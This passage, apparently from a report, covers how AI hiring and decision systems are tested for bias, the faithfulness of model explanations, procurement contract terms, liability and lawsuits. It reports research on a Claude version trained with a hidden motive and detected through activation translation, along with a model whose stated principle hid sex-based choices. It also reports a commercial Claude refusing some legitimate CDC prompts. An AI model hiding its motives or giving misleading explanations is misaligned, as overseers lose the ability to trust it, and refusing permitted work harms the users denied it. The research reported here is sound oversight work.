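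gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right about 70 patients in 100 without the explanation and 80 with it, the explanation has removed 10 of 30 mistakes, a gain of 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, income and other subjects, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own workings that another model can't supply.

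However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

That example was not typical. In the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. This does not contradict Arcuschin and colleagues' results, because the two tests measure different things. If a person's sex changes only a few decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it will still predict nearly all the others, so it can be a good guide to the model's behaviour and still be useless for detecting discrimination.

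### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's written reasons are unreliable, researchers can instead look for the reasons inside the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations, its internal lists of numbers, into sentences. The method uses three copies of the model. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second turns an activation into a description, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, on the theory that such a description must have captured what the numbers represent.

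To test the method, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motive, then had an automated investigator try to find it. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model.

The translations can also be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch a mistake like that by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Training rewards the reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements,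 and try to confirm them by other methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the translations can reveal a user's sex or occupation when the model has inferred it from the context. In hiring, this would show that the model had inferred an applicant's sex, but not that this affected its decision. To test for discrimination, an investigator would still need to change the CV, or edit the activations, and see whether the decision changed.

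The amount of text the method generates also limits its use. Each activation takes hundreds of words or word-parts to describe, so translating every position in a 1,000-word CV would produce a text as long as several novels. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a less demanding tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses one fixed formula per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. An improved version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present this as an early result.

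According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but its interpretability team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A deployer has even less reason to rely on them. Anthropic has released code and trained translators for several open models, but a deployer cannot apply the tools to a model that it reaches only through an interface.

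### What a deployer can do with stated reasons

A deployer can check a model's stated reasons against the record, which requires only the record and someone with time to read it. If the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is a gap in employment and the CV has no gap, the deployer has found a mistake, whether or not that reason decided the case.

Stated reasons are also useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a model rejects a CV in 18 of 20 runs and cites a lack of management experience. The employer can add two years of management experience to the CV and run it another 20 times. If the rejections fall to 5, the experience mattered. If there are still 17, either something else caused the rejections or several weaknesses were each enough for one. The employer can find out which by changing the other weaknesses too.

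If the reasoning mentions an applicant's race, the deployer should investigate. But there can be a gap of several points between racial groups even if a thousand explanations never mention race. The deployer can rule out such a gap only by comparing decisions across groups.

A deployer should not give the model's explanation to the applicant as the cause of the decision. An American lender has to state the actual reasons for refusing credit, and a plausible but untested explanation does not establish them. Having an employee sign the explanation doesn't solve this. To give reasons honestly, the employee has to go back to the record and make the decision again, with the freedom to reach a different one. If that would take too long for every case, the deployer can have a scorecard make the decisions and base the reasons on the points it assigns.

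## Contract terms that give the buyer information and access

An employer can test a language model's stated reasons only if it can send the model altered CVs, which the vendor's terms may not allow. Most of the other remedies described so far also depend on the contract when the system is bought, because they require scores, data or retraining that the vendor controls.

Most deployers are in this position. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. A 2024 survey of British financial firms, cited by Okoro and Radeljić in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), found that 75% of responding firms used AI and that about a third of the uses involved a third party.

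A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it knows least. The seven cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and they often did not renegotiate. Several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

### What each term makes possible

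A documentation term requires the vendor to describe the system's purpose, its training data and what it is designed to predict. If a hospital learns from this description that the software predicts cost rather than illness, it can object before using the software. But the documents describe the system in general and cannot show how it treats the buyer's own applicants or patients.

Test results by group show differences in accuracy that an overall figure hides. A system that is 90% accurate overall might be 95% accurate for a group that makes up four-fifths of the people and only 70% accurate for everyone else. The vendor usually produces these results from its own test data, so the buyer still has to check them against its own cases.

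A contract can give the buyer access to the system's data and logs. A useful log records the input, score, decision and model version for every case. The buyer can combine the log with its own records of people's groups and outcomes to measure gaps between groups in live decisions. It can also use the log to find the facts behind a contested decision.

An audit right may cover only inspection, which means reading the vendor's documents and interviewing its staff. Testing means running the system on cases the buyer has chosen, which can reveal problems the vendor never looked for. The contract should explicitly permit testing in bulk, since some checks take tens of thousands of runs.

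Notice of changes gives the buyer time to repeat its tests before an update takes effect. It is much more useful with a right to stay on the old version, because otherwise the buyer cannot prevent the change. The contract can also require the vendor to say when an upgrade fixes a known bias.

An explanation-support term requires the vendor to supply what the deployer needs to explain a particular decision, such as the inputs used and the points each one received. It matters when the deployer must give people reasons for decisions but only the vendor knows how the system works.

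### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that public bodies can attach to their contracts, and it covers all six of these terms to some degree. Using the template is voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, but a vendor that signs it has to comply. Buyers can obtain these protections now, even though the EU has delayed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. The clauses are also becoming a reference for contracts between private companies, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

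The vendor must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce them. The technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports and state what the system is designed to optimise, how accurate it is for specific groups, and which metrics the vendor used to look for discriminatory effects.

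The vendor must also test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, but the template does not name a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. The annex for required accuracy contains only an instruction to fill it in, and the vendor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A buyer that does not add its own figures will find it hard to prove that a biased system breaches the contract.

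The template requires the system to be clear enough for the buyer to interpret its output, and to keep logs automatically. Real-time access to the logs is optional, as is the article on explaining individual decisions, the most demanding in the template. A vendor that accepts this article must supply everything needed to explain how the system produced a particular output, including source code and training data, and must let the buyer pass this information to the person affected where necessary. Many vendors would probably reject it. For most refusals of a loan or a benefit, a buyer could settle for the person's data, the main reasons and the effect of changing them.

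The audit article is stronger. The buyer may audit once a year, or when the vendor substantially modifies the system, and may appoint an independent auditor. The vendor must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline, and a vendor that misses it is in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays the auditor and the vendor's reasonable costs, but owes the vendor nothing for its time if the vendor has breached its obligations.

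However, the article does not expressly let the auditor run the system on test cases. The template also requires the vendor to test the system in the buyer's environment on request, but the vendor controls that test. A buyer that wants to run its own tests should add that right to the contract.

The template is weakest on changes to the system. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that affects compliance and that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment, or a change that alters the system's purpose. Planned retraining can fall outside this definition even if it widens a gap between groups. The vendor has to update its documents, but it does not have to warn the buyer before a change or restore the old version afterwards.

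In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 revision "really minor" and finds that its commentary gives little help with applying the clauses. The blank annexes support this criticism, because they leave the hardest decisions to buyers that may never have bought AI before.

### Two American memoranda and two meanings of bias

American federal agencies follow purchasing rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender since 30 September 2025 and older contracts renewed since then. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

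Under M-25-22, contracts must let the agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which resembles real cases and which the vendor should not be able to see. This prevents the vendor from tuning the system to pass the test. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one fails.

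These terms give an agency what it needs to test for discrimination, and in this respect go further than the EU's audit article. But M-25-22 does not require the agency to compare groups. It tells agencies to watch for risks to civil rights without naming a metric, so an agency that wants error rates by race or sex has to write that into the contract.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, uses "bias" in a different sense. It implements the presidential order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and applies to large language models. The models must be truthful and must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". One suggested test compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics.

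Discrimination law covers how a system treats people with different protected attributes. A model could give balanced answers about immigration and still reject more women's CVs than men's, so a vendor's compliance with M-26-04 is not evidence that its product is safe to use in hiring.

Under M-26-04, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the methods and results of bias evaluations. They should make these requirements a condition of payment, so that a vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and can wait until they next extend them.

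Both memoranda are in force. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory purchasing rules in May to carry it out. Neither memorandum binds cities, states or private companies.

A stricter federal clause is still a proposal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many shared federal contracts, published a revised draft in June 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the government could test a language model at any time, unannounced, using undisclosed benchmarks. Contractors would have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. These are strong powers, but the government would be testing for ideological slant rather than unequal treatment of groups.

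An earlier draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of prohibited dogma. The June version dropped the example, but a vendor might still hesitate to correct a gap between groups for fear that an agency would call the correction ideological. The draft would also require a model to summarise its reasoning in a form that others can audit. This is a weak safeguard because such summaries often omit what changed the model's answer.

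The revised draft exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and gives contractors a chance to fix a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several changes but said the duties that would pass down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. GSA does not appear to have published a final version since comments closed on 3 August 2026.

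### How purchases escape the contract

Good terms protect a buyer only if it negotiates a contract, and Johnson and colleagues found that cities get much of their AI without negotiating one. They held interviews between December 2023 and June 2024 and checked them against the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies.

In many cities, employees can buy anything below a certain price with a purchasing card. The city then accepts the vendor's standard terms, and the IT department may learn of the purchase only afterwards. Free tools and donations can also escape review. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Price limits make sense for office furniture, where the main risk is wasting money, but a policing tool can do far more harm than that even if it is free.

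Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had under existing contracts, and some would not let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Cities found it much harder to give up software that their daily work depended on.

### When buyers lack leverage or skill

Even where cities did negotiate, vendors often refused basic requests, citing intellectual property. Three employees said vendors had refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups. In one case, a vendor told an IT director that information about its model's performance was proprietary. Her city required every AI purchase to pass a review, so she could cancel the deal. Reviewers in other cities could not cancel deals, and purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

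Other cities got answers they could not use. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance figures but did not know what level of accuracy or error to accept. An audit right would not solve this, since somebody still has to design the test and interpret the result. City employees can do this work, however. In one city, they developed their own measures for a gunshot detection system after the vendor provided neither results nor guidance.

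Many of the employees thought vendors should do this monitoring. Johnson and colleagues disagree, because vendors have little incentive to report unfavourable results and city staff are better placed to decide what matters to residents. The study covered no vendors and only seven cities, mostly large ones that the researchers reached through personal contacts. It therefore cannot show how common these failures are, but smaller cities with fewer specialists are unlikely to do better.

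### What vendors disclose when asked

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, tried to make it easier to ask vendors for information. Its AI FactSheet contains 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and bias. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored how much each FactSheet disclosed, from 1 for little or nothing to 3 for substantial information.

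Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. For training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Vendors were no better at reporting performance. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, although 18 of these mentioned a metric. Others gave figures that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". When asked about performance, one vendor reported how much time its product saved in writing reports.

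One reason is that the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertisements and worry about what competitors might learn. A contract can require the vendor to give the buyer the same information in confidence. This would help only partly, because vendors assume that anything they send to a government may become public under freedom of information laws. A buyer could reduce the risk of disclosure by asking for group results in writing and letting its auditor inspect the more sensitive details without taking copies.

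Some vendors cannot answer because they build their products on another company's model and do not know how that company trained it. In these cases, testing is more useful than documentation, because a city can compare how a chatbot treats different groups without knowing its training data.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation, and pilots, system tests and independent audits to judge quality. One public employee described a vendor that answered more openly because it trusted that the questions were not a trap. Such trust can help a buyer learn about a system's weaknesses, but the buyer still needs enforceable terms in case the relationship breaks down.

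### Shared templates and joint purchasing

The coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members, also offers a standard vendor agreement. It requires vendors to plan for and correct incidents, and to give the buyer a way to monitor and audit performance. Many of the employees in Johnson and colleagues' study used the agreement's language, though most cities planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. A shared template saves a small city from drafting its own terms and makes it harder for vendors to dismiss the city's requests as unusual, but the city still needs someone to read the monitoring and audit results.

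Joint purchasing could also help with that. If twenty cities buy the same system together, they can share the cost of one expert audit and threaten to withdraw much more money than one city could alone. Cities already "piggyback" on other governments' contracts, but they often don't add their own terms, so they inherit any weaknesses in the original. A joint contract should also let each city test the system on its own residents, since an overall result may not hold everywhere.

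Neither approach covers the tools that employees buy by card, so three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap products. One built the review into its central purchasing system. Several employees thought the law should require basic disclosure from anyone selling AI, which would protect buyers with no bargaining power.

### A weak and a strong bias-testing clause

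Suppose a college is buying an early-warning system for struggling students, like the one in the Ontario study. The vendor offers this clause:

> The Vendor shall use reasonable efforts to ensure that the System is free from unfair bias, and shall provide a summary of its bias testing on request.

The vendor could comply by sending a page about its overall accuracy. A stronger clause might read:

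> The College may test the System before first use, once a year, and before any new version takes effect. It must use records of its own students that the Vendor has not seen. The Vendor must provide the access needed for testing and give 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its threshold. Among students who did not complete their course, the test must measure the share the System failed to flag, and compare that share between men and women and between domestic and international students. The System fails if either comparison shows a gap of more than 5 percentage points that is statistically significant at the 5% level. After a failure, the Vendor must supply a corrected version within 60 days at no charge. That version must pass the same test, must not miss a larger share of any group than before, and must flag no more than 25% of all students. Until a version passes, the College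 may use the last one that did, or suspend use and payment. If no version has passed after 60 days, the College may end the contract without penalty.

The metric matches the harm of a struggling student getting no help. Naming the metric in advance prevents the vendor from choosing whichever measure looks best. The result describes the college's own students because the groups and the data come from the college. Testing each new version catches a gap that an update introduces between annual tests.

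The threshold allows for chance variation. If each group contains 400 students who did not complete, and the system misses about 40% of them, the measured gap in miss rates must be at least about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant. A college with smaller groups could combine several years of results, provided the model had not changed.

Without the fourth paragraph, the vendor could close the gap by making the system worse for the group it serves better, or by flagging more students than advisers could contact. Meta's settlement had no such safeguard, and Meta's housing ads reached fewer people after the correction.

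The clause has a weakness in later years. If advisers help flagged students complete their studies, those students are no longer counted in the calculation, so a gap may appear only because the help worked better for one group. The college should record who received help, and run the first test on students who attended before it used the system.

A vendor may charge more for such a clause, or refuse it because no corrected version could meet every condition. A buyer with little leverage should give up the free repair before it gives up the rights to test the system and end the contract. Those two rights adequately address the risk of undetected bias if the buyer has the records and skill to run the test and can manage without the system when it fails, which excludes a city that cannot switch the software off.

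## Contract terms that assign liability and restrict use

The college's clause would let the college test the early-warning system and end the contract, but would not cover the cost if the system had already failed students and they sued. Buyers and vendors divide that cost through warranties, indemnities and liability caps. Vendors also use contracts to forbid some uses of their products.

### How the terms work

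A warranty is a promise that a statement about the system is true. If the statement is false, the buyer can claim its losses but must prove both the breach and the loss. As with the college's testing clause, a breach is easier to prove if the warranty names a measure and a figure, for example that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's among the buyer's own applicants.

An indemnity is usually easier for the buyer to use than a warranty, because a third party's claim triggers it and the buyer may not have to show that the vendor did anything wrong. But vendors often exclude losses caused by the buyer's data, settings or misuse. In hiring, the employer chooses the job criteria and often the threshold, so in almost any case the parties could dispute whether the exclusion applies.

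A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Buyers sometimes negotiate a higher cap for particular risks. A use restriction is the buyer's promise not to use the system in certain ways, and a buyer that breaks it may lose its indemnity. A termination right lets a party end the contract, which stops further harm from the system but doesn't help people the system has already rejected.

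### A claim larger than the cap

In an example with invented figures, an employer pays a vendor $120,000 a year for screening software, and the vendor agrees to indemnify the employer against discrimination claims. Then 400 older applicants sue the employer for age discrimination. The employer settles for $6,000 each, or $2.4 million in total, and spends $600,000 on lawyers.

| Limit on the indemnity | Vendor pays | Employer pays |
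| --- | --- | --- |
| One year's fees | $120,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Five years' fees | $600,000 | $2,400,000 |
| No cap, but excludes the 40% of losses caused by the employer's settings | $1,800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| No limit | $3,000,000 | $0 |

With the most common kind of cap, the vendor pays 4% of the bill. The applicants receive $2.4 million in every row, so the indemnity matters to them only if the employer couldn't pay without it.

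An unlimited indemnity is also worth only what the vendor can pay. If the same fault led to identical claims against 50 customers, they would need $150 million in total. A vendor with $20 million could pay them an average of $400,000 each, which is less than the amount promised in the second row.

### What vendors promise and insurers cover

AI vendors' standard terms favour the vendor. In 2025, Stanford University's CodeX centre published figures from TermScout, a contract analysis company, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws. TermScout's contracts were not a random sample, and large buyers can often negotiate better terms, so the figures are only a rough guide to what vendors finally sign.

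Vendors have been more willing to take on copyright risk. By early 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. These promises don't cover a discrimination claim by a rejected job applicant. Vendors can reasonably argue for treating the two risks differently, because they choose the training data but the customer decides whom to hire. That argument is weaker when the product is built and sold to screen applicants.

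Insurers have started to exclude AI from some policies. They worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time.

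The Verisk exclusions probably matter little for hiring claims, because employers usually insure against such claims under a separate employment practices policy and many screening tools do not generate text or images. Berkley's wording could matter more, because a vendor would probably rely on its professional liability policy to pay an indemnity. Such policies also often exclude liability that exists only because the vendor agreed to it in a contract. A buyer should therefore read the exclusions in the vendor's policy before relying on the indemnity.

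### What the parties cannot change between themselves

A contract binds the parties that sign it. An employer with a full indemnity can recover the cost of a job applicant's claim from its vendor, but it still has to answer the claim. Since 1999, English law has allowed contracts to give outsiders, such as applicants, enforceable rights, but commercial contracts routinely exclude those rights.

Courts may refuse to let a company pass on the whole cost of a discrimination claim. In 2010 a US appeals court rejected a property company's attempt to make its architect reimburse it for settling claims over flats inaccessible to disabled people. The court reasoned that full reimbursement would weaken the company's reason to obey the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. An employer therefore cannot assume that every court would enforce a full indemnity for discrimination.

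Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that under Connecticut's SB 5 law, an employer's use of automated hiring technology has been no defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026. The law covers tools whose scores, rankings or recommendations are a substantial factor in a decision. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection. An employer can still try to recover its losses from the vendor.

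In the EU, a company's legal role depends partly on what it does with a system. Okoro and Radeljić explain that a buyer may take on the duties of a provider, the AI Act's term for a vendor, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it or changes its intended purpose. A contract clause alone does not subject a company to all the Act's duties. The parties can agree who will do the testing and paperwork, but a bank that turns a marketing model into a credit-scoring system cannot avoid becoming a provider by calling itself a customer in the contract.

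### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of whether vendors are themselves liable is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software and had rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers agents to whom employers delegate their traditional functions, and Mobley alleged that employers had let Workday's software reject some applicants and recommend others. A spreadsheet vendor is not an agent on this theory, because a spreadsheet only applies the employer's own rules. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. She had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did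 not decide whether the software had discriminated.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally approved a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 other applicants have since joined. She widened the case in June 2026, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at an earlier hearing she had called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world.

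Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the claims and says its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits, though that would not rule out proxies.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Members of the collective must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have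 to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, since two employers can both reject people while one rejects far more older applicants. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap, according to Workday, because the data they obtained did not include age and so their expert did not analyse it.

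Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but many would find that too expensive. Workday's potential liability would then shrink without the court deciding whether its software discriminates.

If the plaintiffs win, a liability cap in Workday's contracts with employers would not limit what it owes applicants, because the applicants never agreed to the cap. Workday might then try to recover money from its customers. Some software contracts require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's use of the product, so an employer should check for such a clause as well as for the vendor's promises.

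### Use restrictions and how vendors detect breaches

Vendors of general-purpose language models cannot test every use in advance, so they publish usage policies that customers must follow. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing, credit and insurance. For several similar areas, including CV screening, Anthropic's 2025 policy required review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. These requirements applied to consumer-facing uses but not to dealings between businesses, so a shortlist that only a recruiter sees may fall outside them.

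Some breaches are easy to detect. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that can detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a case about military use. But human review by the customer takes place after the model has answered, so although a vendor might notice that a customer is scoring thousands of CVs, it cannot see whether a recruiter reads them before rejecting anyone.

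A vendor that wants to enforce a review requirement needs information from the customer, so it could require the customer to log how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overturn the model's recommendation. If reviewers approve 5,000 rejections in a day and overturn none, the review is probably not genuine. The vendor can then suspend the customer's access, but it gives up revenue to protect people who are not its customers.

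Restrictions can also block legitimate work. According to the court order, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this.

### When a powerful customer refuses the limits

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest public test of what happens when a large customer rejects a vendor's restrictions. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance rather than discrimination.

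The department had used Claude under a policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its order, the court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept a new term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

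Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The department held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful tools. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control do not belong to "a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Officials also feared that Claude might stop working during an operation. They cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and an occasion when one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

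Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. This went further than ending a contract, because the designation also restricted other defence contractors' use of Claude.

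Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access models already in use on military systems. She also accepted that the department is free to choose another vendor.

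On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers a vendor whose changes to its product deny the government some function, even if the vendor has good intentions. It reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

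On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The designation upheld on appeal remains in force, as does Lin's ruling against the other one. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other systems.

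The refusal was expensive, but the amount is disputed. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an appeals court noted that Anthropic's chief executive had said the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected, and that the company may have gained some business from the publicity.

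The restrictions let Anthropic refuse to supply its model for the two uses, but could not stop the department from finding another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. An employer that dislikes a vendor's human-review requirement can likewise look for a vendor without one. A law requiring human review would bind every employer it covered, whichever vendor the employer chose.

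### Whether liability makes vendors fix bias

Supporters of strong liability terms argue that a vendor will repair a biased system if it has to pay for the harm. The earlier example shows how much this depends on the liability cap. Suppose the vendor has 50 customers, each with a 2% chance per year of a $3 million claim, so it can expect one claim a year, and preventing those claims would cost $500,000 a year. If the cap is one year's fees, prevention saves the vendor only $120,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to do it. If the cap is five years' fees, prevention saves $600,000 a year, which is more than it costs.

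The cap matters because employers are unlikely to pay for the repair themselves. Under the lower cap, each employer expects to lose $57,600 a year, while its share of the repair would be $10,000. Employers could split the cost if they knew about the bias and could act together, but most do not test for it, and a single employer has no reason to pay $500,000 for a repair that mostly benefits others. The vendor is therefore usually the better party to bear the cost of a fault in the model.

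A stronger objection is that few people sue. Reuters reports little litigation over AI hiring tools, perhaps because many applicants do not know that employers use them. If the chance of a claim were 0.2% instead of 2%, the expected cost of claims would be only $300,000 a year, and even a vendor with unlimited liability would save money by not fixing the bias. Higher liability caps therefore work best alongside tests and disclosure that make bias easier to discover.

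An employer with a full indemnity from the vendor also has less reason to check its threshold or look for gaps among its own applicants. The vendor will probably raise its prices to cover the risk, and may avoid tests whose results a plaintiff could use. It makes more sense for each party to pay for the problems it controls, the vendor for faults in the model and the employer for its own settings, provided that the contract gives both of them the logs they need to tell the two apart.

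Liability terms adequately address a deployer's own financial risk if the indemnity names discrimination claims, the cap is close to the size of a plausible claim, and the vendor has the money or insurance to pay. But they don't correct unfair decisions. An applicant wrongly denied an interview gets one only if somebody finds the mistake and reopens the case.
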